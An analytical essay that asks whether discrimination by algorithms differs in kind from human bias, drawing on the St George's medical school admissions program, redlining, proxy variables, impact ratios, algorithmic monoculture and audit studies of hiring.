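# Whether discrimination by machines differs in kind from human bias and needs different remedies

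## The two claims and the terms needed to judge them

Algorithmic discrimination occurs when a computer system that makes or informs decisions about people unfairly disadvantages some of them because of race, sex or another legally protected characteristic. It also occurs when the system applies a seemingly neutral rule that burdens a group sharing such a characteristic. Employers, banks, hospitals, courts and welfare offices use these systems to rank applicants, set loan terms and choose files to investigate. Researchers disagree about whether discrimination by machines differs in kind from human discrimination and needs its own remedies, or is the same problem in a new setting. An early case from a London medical school provides evidence for both sides.

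In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School and one of its admissions assessors, began writing a program to do the initial screening of applications. This stage eliminated about three-quarters of applicants, while about 70 per cent of those who reached an interview received an offer. Franglen studied how he and his colleagues graded the forms and wrote rules to imitate them. He wanted to save time and remove inconsistencies between assessors, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*. In 1979 the school ran the program alongside the assessors, and it agreed with them 90 to 95 per cent of the time. By 1982 the program did all the initial screening.

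The application form did not ask about race. The program inferred it from surname and place of birth, sorted applicants into "Caucasian" and "non-Caucasian", and weighted the score against the second group. According to IEEE Spectrum, the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that investigated the school, found that a non-European name could worsen an applicant's score by 15 points and that being a woman worsened it by three on average. *A Blot on the Profession*, an editorial in the British Medical Journal (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), reported that as many as 60 of the 2,000 applicants each year may have been denied an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. The school interviewed about a quarter of its applicants, so that is roughly one lost interview for every eight granted.

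*A racist episode a necessary reminder* (Collier, 2020) describes how the discrimination was discovered in November 1986. Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, was walking past an office where an administrator, William Evans, was entering application forms. Collier asked Evans to set one applicant to male and Caucasian, and the score was 19, low enough for an interview. With the same applicant set to female and non-Caucasian, the score rose to 37, which meant rejection. The 18-point gap equals the sum of the Commission's two penalties. Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, reported the program to the Commission, which published its findings on 25 February 1988. According to a minister's statement to Parliament, recorded in Hansard's *St George's Medical School* (1988), the school accepted the allegations as proven. It later offered places to three people it had rejected.

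Without the code, St George's would have looked rather good. Lowry and Macpherson noted that about 12 per cent of its students had non-European names, against 5 per cent at the Westminster Medical School. Times Higher Education's *Figure it out* later used St George's to show that a well-represented minority does not prove admissions are fair. Proving discrimination by human selectors takes far more work. *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups* (1995) followed 6,901 people who applied to the 28 British medical schools in 1990. After allowing for qualifications and some other predictors, it found that applicants from ethnic minorities were 1.46 times less likely to be accepted (95 per cent confidence interval 1.19 to 1.74). A European surname predicted acceptance better than ethnic origin did, which suggested direct discrimination. Such a result shows a pattern across thousands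 of decisions, but not which selector penalised whom or by how much. At St George's, anyone who opened the program could see the penalty and whom it applied to.

### Two readings of the case

Those who think machine bias is a different problem argue that it is wider and longer-lasting than human bias, and that adjusting a system's outputs does not fix it. At St George's, the program applied the same penalties to every applicant, so no lenient assessor could make up for a harsh one, and it ran for about four years. IEEE Spectrum concluded that by codifying the selectors' habits, Franglen ensured that their biases would replay "in perpetuity". Restoring the three points women lost would have left in place a program designed to copy biased selectors.

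The rival claim is that machine bias is easier to find and to fix. Collier changed two entries on a screen and saw the score change, but nobody can show a panel the same candidate twice, once as a white man and once as a black woman, and have the panel forget the first showing. A programmer can also delete a penalty, while a prejudiced assessor may not know that he applies one. On this view the program did the applicants no new harm either, since, as Lowry and Macpherson stressed, it reflected a bias already in the system rather than introducing one. But the case also gives reason to doubt that machine bias will be fixed, because the evidence was in the code for years and the people who could read it did nothing. Collier reports that a senior committee reviewed the program before the school adopted it and saw nothing wrong, and that when Evans raised the alarm in 1984 his line manager told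 him to keep the matter confidential.

Much of the dispute depends on what counts as a difference in kind. Here it means a feature that the comparable human process lacks at any size and that defeats remedies that work on that process. Any other difference is one of degree. Affecting 2,000 applicants a year is not by itself a difference in kind, because a human panel with a shared prejudice can affect just as many. By this standard, the St George's case looks like a difference of degree, and the program's discrimination was easier to prove than a panel's. But the program served only one school and Franglen wrote every rule by hand, whereas most of the systems now in dispute learn their own rules.

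### How a model learns, and where bias enters

A model of this sort learns from past cases, each made up of inputs, such as exam grades or income, and a label, which is the recorded outcome the model should predict, such as whether someone was hired or repaid a loan. In a simple version, every input has a weight, which starts out arbitrary. A training program computes a score for a past case, compares it with the label, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. It repeats this across all the cases until the errors stop shrinking. Staff then enter the inputs for new people, whose outcomes are not yet known, and a cutoff turns each score into a decision. Franglen did much of this training by hand, modifying his rules until they matched the panel. In automated training, though, nobody needs to write a penalty for women. If past selectors graded women below men with the same marks, training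 will tend to produce a weight against women because that reduces the error.

Bias can enter through the label, which is often a stand-in for what the decider cares about. St George's presumably wanted good doctors, but its program was designed to match the panel's gradings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* gives the example of tools that predict reoffending from arrest records. Courts care about crime, but arrests depend on where the police patrol as well as on who offends. Every stand-in has some error. When the error is larger for one group than for another, the model learns that gap as if it were a real difference between the groups.

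Bias can also enter through the sample. Suppose a lender trains a model on 10,000 past borrowers, of whom 100 belong to a small minority, and five of those 100 defaulted. The model has only five examples of default in that group to learn from. A sample can mirror the population and still include too few people from a small group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore separates two demands that people often confuse: that data represent the population, and that they contain enough of each group for equally reliable results. Including enough people from a group may still not be sufficient, because those people may be atypical of it. Researchers traced one weakness of face-recognition tools on women to training photographs of celebrities. Famous women wear more make-up than other women, so the tools had learned to treat make-up as a sign of being female.

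A proxy is a permitted input that carries information about a protected characteristic, as surname and birthplace did at St George's. Deleting the race column from the data therefore has limited effect. In a segregated city, postcodes supply much of the same information, and a training procedure will use them if doing so reduces error. Philosophers dispute how broadly to define a proxy. On one narrow account, an input is a proxy only if it predicts the outcome solely because it tracks the protected characteristic. A postcode fails that test in lending because it also tracks wealth. This account seems too narrow for diagnosing a system, since the applicant loses the loan either way. Accurate inputs can also cause harm. If past discrimination left black families with less wealth, a lender who scores wealth correctly still bases the new decision on the effects of that discrimination, and more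 accurate data will not help.

Finally, bias can enter through how people use the score, which inspecting the model alone cannot reveal. A tool might wrongly rate many black defendants as likely to reoffend. The error gravely wrongs those defendants if judges use the rating to keep them in jail, but it may do them no harm, or even some good, if an agency uses the rating to offer help with housing.

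### Treatment, impact and a ratio

Discrimination law distinguishes between disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment, which Europeans call direct discrimination, means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. St George's is an example, because the program gave the same applicant a worse score once Evans changed the sex and race on the screen. Disparate impact, or indirect discrimination in Europe, means a neutral rule that disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. An employer can cause it without thinking about ethnicity, for example by demanding a diploma that the job does not need in a town where one ethnic group seldom has it. Knappenberger (2026) explains in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* that a worker bringing such a claim in the United States has had to show that a specific policy caused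 a significant statistical disparity. The employer could answer that the policy served a legitimate business purpose, and the worker then had to show that a less discriminatory alternative existed.

Proxies make the two hard to tell apart. An algorithm that marks down graduates of certain women's colleges doesn't use sex as an input, yet nearly everyone it marks down is a woman. American courts have been slow to call this disparate treatment. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court declined to treat veteran status as a proxy for sex, although almost all veterans were then men. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this was partly because the non-veterans included men as well as women. By the same reasoning, courts might not call the women's-college rule disparate treatment, since most women never attended a women's college.

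The usual first measure of disparate impact is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. Suppose 200 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the employer interviews 60 of the men and 21 of the women. The selection rates are 30 per cent for men and 21 per cent for women, so the impact ratio for women is 21 ÷ 30 = 0.70. US guidance treats a value below 0.8 as a warning sign, so this employer should look further; interviewing 24 women would have brought the ratio to exactly 0.8. The measure is crude, since if only ten women apply and two get interviews, the ratio is 0.67, and one more interview raises it to 1. It also does not show what causes the selection rates, and a school in St George's position might pass comfortably while deducting points for surnames.

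The guidance containing the 0.8 figure may be withdrawn, though the arithmetic will remain useful either way. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency for job discrimination, has listed among its plans a final rule to rescind that guidance, the Uniform Guidelines of 1978, according to *The Big Ten*, a summary by the law firm Constangy. The National Law Review pointed out that the plan was a statement of intent and changed no law. By 20 October 2026, however, the agency had sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

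### Correcting a system and redesigning it

Debiasing is one of two ways to repair a disparity. It means changing a model's data, training or outputs to shrink a chosen measure of group disparity, while keeping the model's purpose and use the same. Birhane's entry on algorithmic bias in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science sorts the techniques by when they are applied. Before training, engineers can reweight or resample past cases so that a neglected group counts for more. During training, they can add a constraint that penalises unequal results, and afterwards they can shift the cutoff for decisions. Birhane doubts that these techniques are enough, arguing that the injustices at issue extend well beyond data and code.

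System-level redesign means changing what the system predicts, what people do with the prediction, who decides, how many systems decide, or whether a system is used at all. Removing the two penalties from Franglen's program and otherwise running it as before would have been debiasing. Redesign could have meant building a program to predict who would complete the course, or returning the screening to trained assessors. The Commission's recommendations leaned towards redesign. It wanted no one to have sole responsibility for any stage of selection, and it held all staff who took part responsible for finding out what the program contained. It also wanted the application form to ask about racial origin, because selection rates by race can't be monitored without that information.

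The distinction matters for the first claim because "not curable by adjusting outputs" rules out only one form of debiasing. Redesigning the system might still fix the problem easily. Human institutions sometimes need redesign too. A panel that still marks women down after a training course may need a different procedure or different members. To establish a difference in kind, one would have to show that a remedy that works on the comparable human process fails on the machine.

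### The decisions, in order

Suppose the dean of St George's had acted on the several letters about selection that Collier wrote to him before that November. He would first have had to choose a comparison, since the program might look bad beside one careful assessor, no worse than the panel it replaced, and better than the other London schools. Next he would have measured the bias of the program and of that comparison in the same way. To test the claim that machines spread and prolong bias, he would then have checked whether the people the program refused were also refused everywhere else they applied, and whether the bias was fading, holding steady or growing from year to year.

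With those answers, he could have tried a correction and tested it on both old files and real admissions. If the disparity persisted or came back by another route, he would have had to consider redesign, including a return to reading the forms by hand. The last question, which may matter most to a rejected applicant, is what a court or regulator can order, and whether the order applies to the institution that used the system or to whoever built it.

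## Choosing the comparison: a person, an institution or a whole market

The St George's dean's choice of comparison could have determined the answer before he measured anything. The definition of a difference in kind leaves this choice open because it refers to "the comparable human process", which people interpret in different ways.

If a bank refuses a woman a loan because its model scored her badly, her lawyer might compare the model with one loan officer, with the credit department the bank used to run, or with all the lenders in the city. The same two-step test applies to each comparison. The first step is to imagine the human process scaled up to decide as many cases as the model, and see whether the feature suspected of making machine bias different appears there too. If it does not, the second step is to check whether the feature defeats remedies that work on people.

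### Against one person

*Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* (Mullainathan, 2019) makes the best-known comparison with individual decision-makers, using two of the economist's own studies. One was an experiment in which employers favoured fictitious applicants with white-sounding names, and the other found that health-care software underestimated the needs of black patients. The experiment took months of faxing résumés and waiting for employers to call, while testing the software was routine because the researchers could feed it patient records and compare its scores by race. Mullainathan argues that the software was also easier to fix, just as a camera that does not register dark skin is much easier to fix than a photographer who fails to see dark-skinned people. The experiment found bias on average without identifying a guilty firm, and implicit-bias training has modest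 effects at best, whereas both the researchers and the manufacturer built a corrected version of the software.

The argument has conditions, most of which Mullainathan states himself. In a talk earlier that year, *Discrimination by Algorithm and People* (2019), he said that researchers very rarely get to study such an algorithm from the inside. In his column, he calls for companies to store the data they use to build and test algorithms, and for a well-funded agency to audit it. He did not think the United States had proper regulation of this sort. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) adds that examining an algorithm's code would almost certainly cost plaintiffs less than affidavits, testimony and bias tests of human deciders, but this helps only plaintiffs who can get the code.

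In the talk, Mullainathan also limited his claim to decisions that depend on predicting one measurable outcome. Pretrial release in the United States is such a decision, because judges must by law consider only the risk that a defendant will flee or, in some states, endanger the public. In simulations on New York data, a model could have jailed about 40 per cent fewer people with no increase in crime. The gain was about the same when the researchers required equal release rates for all races. Parole does not meet the condition, because the risk of reoffending is only a small part of the decision. Hiring looks more doubtful than pretrial release, although Mullainathan counts it as suitable. Manish Raghavan, who led a study of 19 vendors of hiring software, told Fortune (2019) that recommending more people does not guarantee recommending the right ones.

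Unlike Mullainathan, who contrasts the two, the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson argues in *Algorithmic Bias* (2020) that human and machine biases belong to one natural kind, meaning a grouping that exists in the world and supports explanation, as gold does. She illustrates this with a simple program that judges whether people are good with computers. The program finds the five people in its data nearest in age to a newcomer and gives the newcomer the rating that most of them have. If most older people in the data struggled with computers, the program will rate an older newcomer badly, although no line of its code mentions a stereotype. Johnson then imagines an academic who rushes to help an elderly colleague join a video call, despite sincerely believing that older people are just as good with computers as anyone else. The academic may have concluded that the colleague needed help by likening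 the colleague to people met before. Neither the program nor the academic has a stored stereotype that anyone could delete.

Johnson's argument about remedies starts from proxies. Postcodes can stand in for race, and trust in Fox News, whose median viewer was 65, can stand in for age. A person can make such a substitution without noticing. Removing the proxies tends to reduce accuracy. A philosophy department that hides applicants' names will still look at their publications, which can stand in for gender because women wrote 14 to 16 per cent of published papers in the field while making up about a quarter of its faculty. If the department ignores publications, it loses much of its evidence of what it calls merit. Johnson concludes that algorithmic bias has no purely algorithmic solution, because the correlations come from the society that produced the data.

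*Fuck the Algorithm* (2025), a philosophy paper named after a chant against Britain's automated exam grades during the pandemic, points out that Johnson considers only biased datasets and so sidesteps whether algorithms themselves can be biased. The objection applies even to Johnson's own example. If the programmer lets 500 neighbours vote instead of five, a small group with an unusual pattern will lose every vote, however good the data. But people also choose how coarsely to generalise, so this looks like another similarity between human and machine bias.

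It also matters which person the lawyer chooses. Kricheli-Katz and Matalon divide discrimination into three kinds, based on personal taste, prejudice or statistically accurate generalisation. They argue that AI systems may reduce the first two but cannot avoid the third, because these systems generalise from large databases. But people generalise too, and *Differences That Make a Difference* describes profiling, whether by intuition or by data mining, as a universal feature of human cognition.

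Johnson and Mullainathan can both be right, because two biases may arise in the same way even if one of them is in a system that engineers can copy, rerun and edit. Mullainathan told Communications of the ACM, for *Keeping Algorithms Fair*, that a biased algorithm should make us worry even more about human decision-making. According to his column's subheading, the similarities between the two end with the harm they do. But being easier to repair is not a difference in kind as defined here, because it doesn't make any remedy fail. Comparing a machine with one person therefore provides very little support for the critics of machines.

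### Against an institution

Some of those critics instead hold that AI has no place in some high-stakes decisions. Axios' *A tug-of-war over biased AI* (2019) called them "bias-blockers" and reported their resistance when Mullainathan's column appeared. Their complaint is about how institutions should be allowed to treat people, and comparing one model with one loan officer does not address it.

*When Is Automated Decision Making Legitimate?* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2023) compares machine learning with institutions rather than with individual people. It responds to a common defence of hard-to-understand models, which is that people are hard to understand too. Banks, employers and universities seldom let one person decide at their own discretion. They use bureaucracies, in which many people with set roles apply formal rules, partly because individual judgement is erratic. Bureaucracies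 often also give applicants reasons and a chance to challenge mistakes. In a passage the text quotes, the legal scholar Katherine Strandburg argues that institutions require reasons because human deciders are inscrutable and prone to error. A bank therefore cannot excuse an unexplained score by pointing out that its loan officers' decisions were also hard to understand.

What an applicant loses depends on what the institution automates. In the simplest case, programmers translate written rules into software. The software applies the rules consistently, but the programmers may misread the policy or fill its gaps themselves, and applicants can't enter facts that nobody anticipated. One system for allocating home care had a field for foot problems, and an assessor recorded that a client had none because the client was an amputee. Barocas and colleagues stress that machine learning causes none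 of these problems.

An institution can also train a model to imitate its staff's past judgements, which is what Franglen did by hand. A model that marks essays might agree with teachers fairly well by rewarding sophisticated vocabulary, without checking whether the argument makes sense. It can copy the teachers' prejudices and also make mistakes no teacher would make.

Predictive optimisation, as Barocas and colleagues call it, is the greatest departure from older practice. Staff choose an outcome to predict, such as university grades, and the training procedure works out how much weight to give each piece of information. An admissions committee that once argued over the value of leadership or hardship now argues mainly over the target. This can make decision-makers more honest about their aims. A study of American housing aid found that authorities ranked veterans above households with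 especially heavy rents, seldom giving an explicit reason. Naming a target would have forced them to say what the aid was for. Kleinberg, Ludwig and Mullainathan likewise argue that using algorithms exposes trade-offs between competing values. But a committee usually cares about more than any one target can measure, and applicants with exceptional circumstances have nobody to explain them to.

Many human offices give no reasons and allow no appeal, so the lack of these in automated decisions is not a difference in kind. Barocas and colleagues concede that bureaucracies can be as capricious and inscrutable as individuals, and more dehumanising. They also think that institutions could add procedural protections to many automated systems but avoid doing so because the protections reduce the savings, so on their account a bank that denies a refused borrower an appeal does so to save money.

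Discretion is a harder case. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) draws on work by Alkhatib and Bernstein to contrast a caseworker with a predictive model. A caseworker who meets a case the policy did not foresee can rethink the policy on the spot. The model keeps applying the boundary it has learned, sometimes with misplaced confidence, until someone reviews the result. Yet institutions can remove discretion from people too. Narayanan's example is a Facebook moderator who could not get a racist post taken down because the rules did not cover an insult that arose only from the picture and caption together. The remedy for both is to send unusual cases to someone with authority to depart from the rule.

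### Redlining as a test

The United States had something close to a national lending algorithm before lenders had computers. In the 1930s the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, a federal agency, graded neighbourhoods in more than 200 cities. It gave nearly all black neighbourhoods the lowest grade, which its maps showed in red. The Federal Housing Administration, founded in 1934, insured private mortgages and told its appraisers to treat racial mixing as a threat to property values. Lenders across the country wanted the insurance, so they had reason to follow the agency's standards. Historians dispute how far the maps guided lending, and the insurance rules probably mattered more. Congress did not outlaw racial discrimination in housing loans until 1968.

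Redlining was uniform and nationwide, and it lasted more than thirty years. A sympathetic loan officer could do little about it, and a black family refused an insured mortgage at one bank had no reason to expect better at the next. Anyone who thinks machine discrimination differs in kind because it is large, consistent or durable has to explain why redlining, a human practice with all three features, is not a counterexample.

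Congress banned race as a ground for refusal in 1968, required lenders from 1975 to disclose where they lent, and in 1977 gave banks a duty to serve the whole of their communities. These remedies did not rely on changing appraisers' minds. A bank could meet the disclosure rule and the duty to serve equally well whether a model or a credit department made its lending decisions. The ban is weaker against a model, which can infer much of the same information about race from postcodes, but human lenders could also refuse applicants because of their postcode.

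Someone had to draw the red lines, though, whereas a training procedure can produce similar ones without anyone intending or noticing it. Johnson's academic shows that people can also discriminate without realizing it, so this too seems to be a difference of degree, but it could still matter a great deal to a court that looks for intent.

### Against a whole market

A borrower who is refused a loan can usually apply somewhere else. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2022) consider what happens when that stops working. They focus on arbitrary decisions, meaning ones that do not serve the decider's own aims. Suppose a lender's data include a few graduates of one college, all of whom happened to default. A model might learn to refuse everyone from that college, and the lender would lose good customers for no benefit.

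Creel and Hellman start from the premise that one such refusal wrongs nobody. The lender has made a poor business decision, but a borrower who objects is in effect telling it to pursue its own interests more efficiently, and it is hard to see why the lender owes her that. They make exceptions for criminal justice, for decision-makers who promised to use other criteria, and for refusals based on race and similar grounds.

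They next argue that algorithms make the same errors in many places. More than a third of the Fortune 100 companies used the same screening firm, HireVue, and even rival developers often train on the same data. Different image-recognition models trained on one popular collection of photographs rely on the same background textures, so they classify a squirrel on a wet stone as a sea lion with high confidence. Breaking up a dominant vendor therefore might not be enough to prevent shared errors.

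Creel and Hellman start from the moral premise that shutting someone out of much of an important sector, such as jobs or loans, needs a justification. Exclusion by an arbitrary tool has no justification, because the tool does not help even the firm that uses it. They conclude that the remedy should target the uniformity across firms and need not address the arbitrariness.

Uniformity concentrates wrong refusals on the same people. Suppose five lenders each wrongly refuse 30 per cent of creditworthy applicants, and 1,000 such applicants apply to all five. The lenders will make about 1,500 wrong refusals in total, whether or not they use the same model. If they err independently, the chance that all five refuse a given applicant is 0.3 to the fifth power, or 0.00243, so only two or three people get no loan. If they share one model and one cutoff, 300 people get no loan. An audit of any single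 lender would find the same error rate in both cases.

Creel and Hellman's preferred remedy is to choose at random among equally accurate models that make different mistakes. In their example, 1,000 people apply for a job and ten are well qualified. One model finds all ten except Juan, and an equally accurate model finds all except Alice. If every employer uses the first model, Juan never makes a shortlist. If employers pick one of the two models at random for each decision, both candidates have a chance, and overall accuracy stays the same.

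Barocas and colleagues doubt this argument's opening premise. They think people would object to an employer who chose staff by coin flip or shoe colour, even if other employers were hiring, because such an important decision calls for some respect. If they are right, each arbitrary refusal is already a wrong, even when the refusals are spread across different people. The premise about shared errors needs factual support, because two firms can buy from the same vendor and still use different cutoffs or train on their own records. A vendor's customer list therefore proves little without data on who gets refused everywhere.

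The moral premise applies, awkwardly, even to accurate predictions. If every lender correctly predicts that a man will default, he is shut out as completely as if they were all wrong. Creel and Hellman accept that even an accurate tool may then lack sufficient justification. Their complaint is therefore about total exclusion by anybody, and redlining excluded people without machines. Their remedy, drawing models at random, helps Juan only if some of the models would choose him. If they all mark down women, the draw changes nothing for women as a group, which limits its use against discrimination in the legal sense.

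Even so, the claim of a difference in kind is strongest under this comparison. A market of independent lenders lacks the suspect feature at any size, because each additional lender makes it less likely that an applicant will be rejected by all of them. When lenders share a model, a rejected applicant also gains nothing by applying to another lender that uses it. But this argument assumes that human lenders decide independently, and mortgage lenders in 1940 did not. Whether machines have changed a particular market depends on how much its human decision-makers varied before.

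### Whether the model is the right thing to compare

Every comparison so far has had a model on one side. Narayanan, who also co-wrote the chapter on bureaucracy, thinks this is a category error because fairness is a property of a whole decision-making system, including the officials who read the score and the people it affects. When Kentucky judges began to receive risk scores for bail decisions, white defendants gained more than black ones because judges in mostly white rural counties became more lenient than judges in racially mixed cities did. Within the same county, black and white defendants saw similar gains.

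Narayanan also argues that the fairness debate starts with the wrong question. Journalists found that a risk tool used in American courts wrongly flagged black defendants as dangerous far more often than white ones. He asks whether it would be just to jail people for crimes they might commit even if the error rates were equal. Hiring software raises a similar problem, because vendors advertise their bias audits but, as far as he knows, have never let independent auditors check whether the products predict job performance. Reporters raised a candidate's score on one video-interview tool by digitally adding a bookshelf to the background. Such a tool could treat men and women identically and still be unfit to select candidates.

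Narayanan is persuasive about the order in which to ask the questions, but less so if he means that measuring the model has little use. Someone had to rule out racial bias in the Kentucky scores before blaming geography. He grants that the fairness movement has had some successes, such as Amazon's scrapping of a biased résumé screener, and that nobody has shown whether small fixes delay larger reforms. His argument implies that the refused borrower's lawyer should compare the bank, including its model, staff and complaints desk, with the bank before it adopted the model.

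### What each comparison predicts about remedies

If a single person is the right comparison, correcting the model should work, and sooner than retraining loan officers would. Johnson would add that as long as women, black people or the elderly face obstacles outside the bank, removing the proxies for these groups will make the model's predictions somewhat worse, and that engineers can't fix those obstacles.

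If the comparison is an institution, the borrower could still have a grievance after the correction. The new model may refuse men and women at equal rates and still leave her unable to learn why it refused her or to point out an error in her file. The bank would have to redesign the system, either by giving reasons and hearing appeals again or by reconsidering what it is predicting.

Under the market comparison, neither repair will be enough while all the lenders use the same model, because every lender will still turn away anyone the model wrongly rejects. That is a reason to use several models, or to choose among them at random. This can conflict with the advice from comparing the model with one person. A regulator who required every lender to adopt the least biased model would reduce the bias at each bank and create the uniform market that Creel and Hellman fear. A shared model is quick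 to repair, however, because its vendor can correct it once for every lender, while the ban of 1968 had to change practice at thousands of separate institutions.

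## Measuring discrimination by people and by machines

To compare the bank's model with any human process, the refused borrower's lawyer needs a measure of discrimination in each, preferably the same measure. Most of the direct evidence comes from hiring, where researchers can study fictitious applicants as well as real ones.

### People: one application under two names

The standard way to measure discrimination by people is the correspondence experiment. Researchers write fictitious applications with comparable qualifications, randomly assign each a name that suggests a race or sex, send them to real vacancies and count the replies. Because the names are assigned at random, a gap in replies too large to be due to chance must come from the names. The result is an average over many employers.

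The best-known of these experiments, published in 2004, is the one Mullainathan contrasted with the testing of software. He and the economist Marianne Bertrand answered help-wanted advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers. Applicants with distinctively white names such as Emily and Greg received 50 per cent more callbacks than equivalent applicants called Lakisha or Jamal, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's *A Discrimination Report Card* (2024).

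That experiment sampled whatever jobs the newspapers carried, so it could not identify which firms discriminated. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters applied repeatedly to the same firms. They picked 108 of the largest US employers and aimed to sample 125 entry-level vacancies at each, every one in a different county. They planned to send each vacancy eight applications, in pairs a day or two apart, with a distinctively Black name on one of each pair and a distinctively white name on the other. They sent 83,643 applications in all and allowed 30 days for a call, text or email in response.

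Employers replied to 25.1 per cent of the white-named applications and 23.0 per cent of the Black-named ones. The gap was about two percentage points, or 9 per cent of the Black rate, compared with about three points, or 50 per cent, in the earlier experiment. Comparing only the relative gaps is misleading, because employers replied nearly three times as often in the newer experiment. The impact ratios also differ widely, at 0.67 for the earlier experiment and 0.92 for the later one. The later result would therefore comfortably pass the 0.8 check, even though the names alone caused the gap.

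The average also hides how much firms differed. The fifth of firms with the largest racial gaps accounted for nearly half of the replies that Black applicants lost, which makes this discrimination about as concentrated among firms as income is among American households. Firms varied even more by sex than by race, but the average gap between men and women was close to zero because some firms favoured men and others favoured women.

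Identifying the worst firms takes a lot of data. With 1,000 applications to one firm and a reply rate of 24 per cent, the chance error in the racial gap would be about 2.7 points if every reply were independent, which is more than the average gap. Sending pairs to the same vacancy reduces that error, and Kline and colleagues also used the pattern across all 108 firms to judge each one. They identified 23 firms as discriminating against Black applicants, with a false discovery rate of at most 5 per cent, so they expected no more than about one of the 23 to be wrongly identified. Those firms accounted for nearly 40 per cent of the replies that Black applicants lost to discrimination. But eight applications to a vacancy are far too few to show whether a particular manager is biased or why a particular applicant got no reply.

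Firms whose replies came from a few central phone numbers had much smaller racial gaps than firms whose replies came from many. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that making decisions more uniform by taking discretion away from local managers can reduce discrimination as well as spread it. Other researchers have since used the same data as a benchmark for what independent deciders would do.

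The experiment measures employers' first replies, not whom they eventually hire. It also detects only disparate treatment, not disparate impact, because the two applicants in each pair have comparable qualifications. If an employer requires an unnecessary diploma, Emily and Lakisha either both have it or both lack it, so comparing their replies won't show whether the requirement excludes more Black applicants.

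### Machines: running the model again

A tester can change one entry in a model's input and leave everything else alone, as Collier did at St George's. Auditors of language models do much the same when they swap the names in a prompt. The test is quick and exact, but like the correspondence experiment, it can miss discrimination that works through other entries. If a model marks down graduates of women's colleges, for example, changing Andrew to Anna on the form will not change the score. To catch that, the tester has to run the model on a large set of real applicants and compare the results for men and women. A model can pass either test while failing the other.

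Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, argue that this ability to experiment should make discrimination easier to prove when an algorithm is involved. They concede that reading a learned model's code will not reveal what it does, so someone has to run it. But in a hiring case, a court needs to know why women were hired less often than men and whether the law counts that reason as discrimination, which seldom requires understanding the code.

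Their argument depends on distinguishing two programs, a "screener" that scores applicants and a "trainer" that produces the screener from past cases. Before running the trainer, people must specify which outcome it should predict, which inputs it may use and which past cases it should learn from. A court can examine each of these choices. If an employer trained a model to find high-revenue salespeople, for example, the court can ask whether revenue was a reasonable outcome to choose. With a human manager, the court would first have to work out what the manager was looking for, and the manager may lie about it. Kleinberg and colleagues also cite psychological research suggesting that people often do not know why they made a choice and construct their reasons afterwards.

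An investigator can then try to trace a gap to its source. Suppose a model selects 30 per cent of men and 21 per cent of women, and its label is each past employee's total sales. The investigator retrains it on sales per hour, and the women's rate rises to 27 per cent. Most of the gap then came from a label that penalised part-time staff, who in this firm were mostly women. If the gap had stayed the same, the investigator would look next at the inputs and the sample, and then at disadvantages outside the firm, such as worse schools. An investigator cannot run the same test on a manager, whose memory cannot be retrained on different data. Where managers can overrule the model, the log will also record each time they do.

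All this depends on stored data, access to it and someone to audit it, the conditions that Mullainathan, who was on the team, attached to his own argument. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that without such safeguards, discrimination could become even harder to detect.

The studies that compare people and machines directly give a rough idea of how often the conditions hold. *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?* (Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci, 2024) used a popular commercial tool whose vendor says that it tests for bias but treats the testing process as its own intellectual property, so outsiders cannot check it. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) studied the recommendation system at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. One of the two researchers works there, so they had access to the system, but they lacked data on many people's sex. The portal had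 stopped asking new users for it in 2021 so that recruiters could not take it into account. To measure the bias that this was meant to prevent, the researchers had to infer many people's sex from their first names. These are only two cases, but both organisations cooperated with researchers, and others are probably harder to examine.

Researchers who cannot get access to a hiring model can still run a correspondence experiment. Kline's team applied through the firms' own hiring websites and did not need to know whether a person or a program read the applications. The team also checked whether the gaps varied with the outside company that supplied the website, and found little sign that they did, which suggests that screening software did not explain the differences between firms. A secret hiring model is therefore about as hard to examine as a human employer. This counts against a difference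 in kind, but only to a limited extent, because it is much harder to invent a hospital patient or a benefit claimant with years of official records than to invent a job applicant.

### A job portal where recruiters beat the model

Jobindex is useful because people and a model did the same task there. For each vacancy, its recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contact around 15 to 25 people. Since 2023, they have first been shown 100 candidates recommended by a model, which they may consult or skip. Kaya and Bogers analysed 58,765 vacancies over 27 months and computed what is in effect an impact ratio for women, using everyone whose CV was online as the pool.

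When recruiters skipped the recommendations, the ratio among the people they contacted was 0.81. If Jobindex had contacted the model's top candidates, it would have been 0.70. When recruiters consulted the recommendations and then searched on their own, it was 0.85, the best of the three. Kaya and Bogers conclude that people and the model together did better than either alone.

The recruiters' lead over the model looks solid, but the benefit of combining them is less certain. Recruiters chose when to consult the model's list, often based on the vacancy's industry and how difficult it seemed. The model's top candidates had a ratio of 0.71 on the vacancies where recruiters consulted the list and 0.70 overall, which implies roughly 0.68 on the rest. The consulted vacancies were therefore more favorable to women before any recruiter got involved, and that difference of about 0.03 could account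 for much of the rise from 0.81 to 0.85. Jobindex could settle the question by randomly deciding, for each vacancy, whether the recruiter sees the list.

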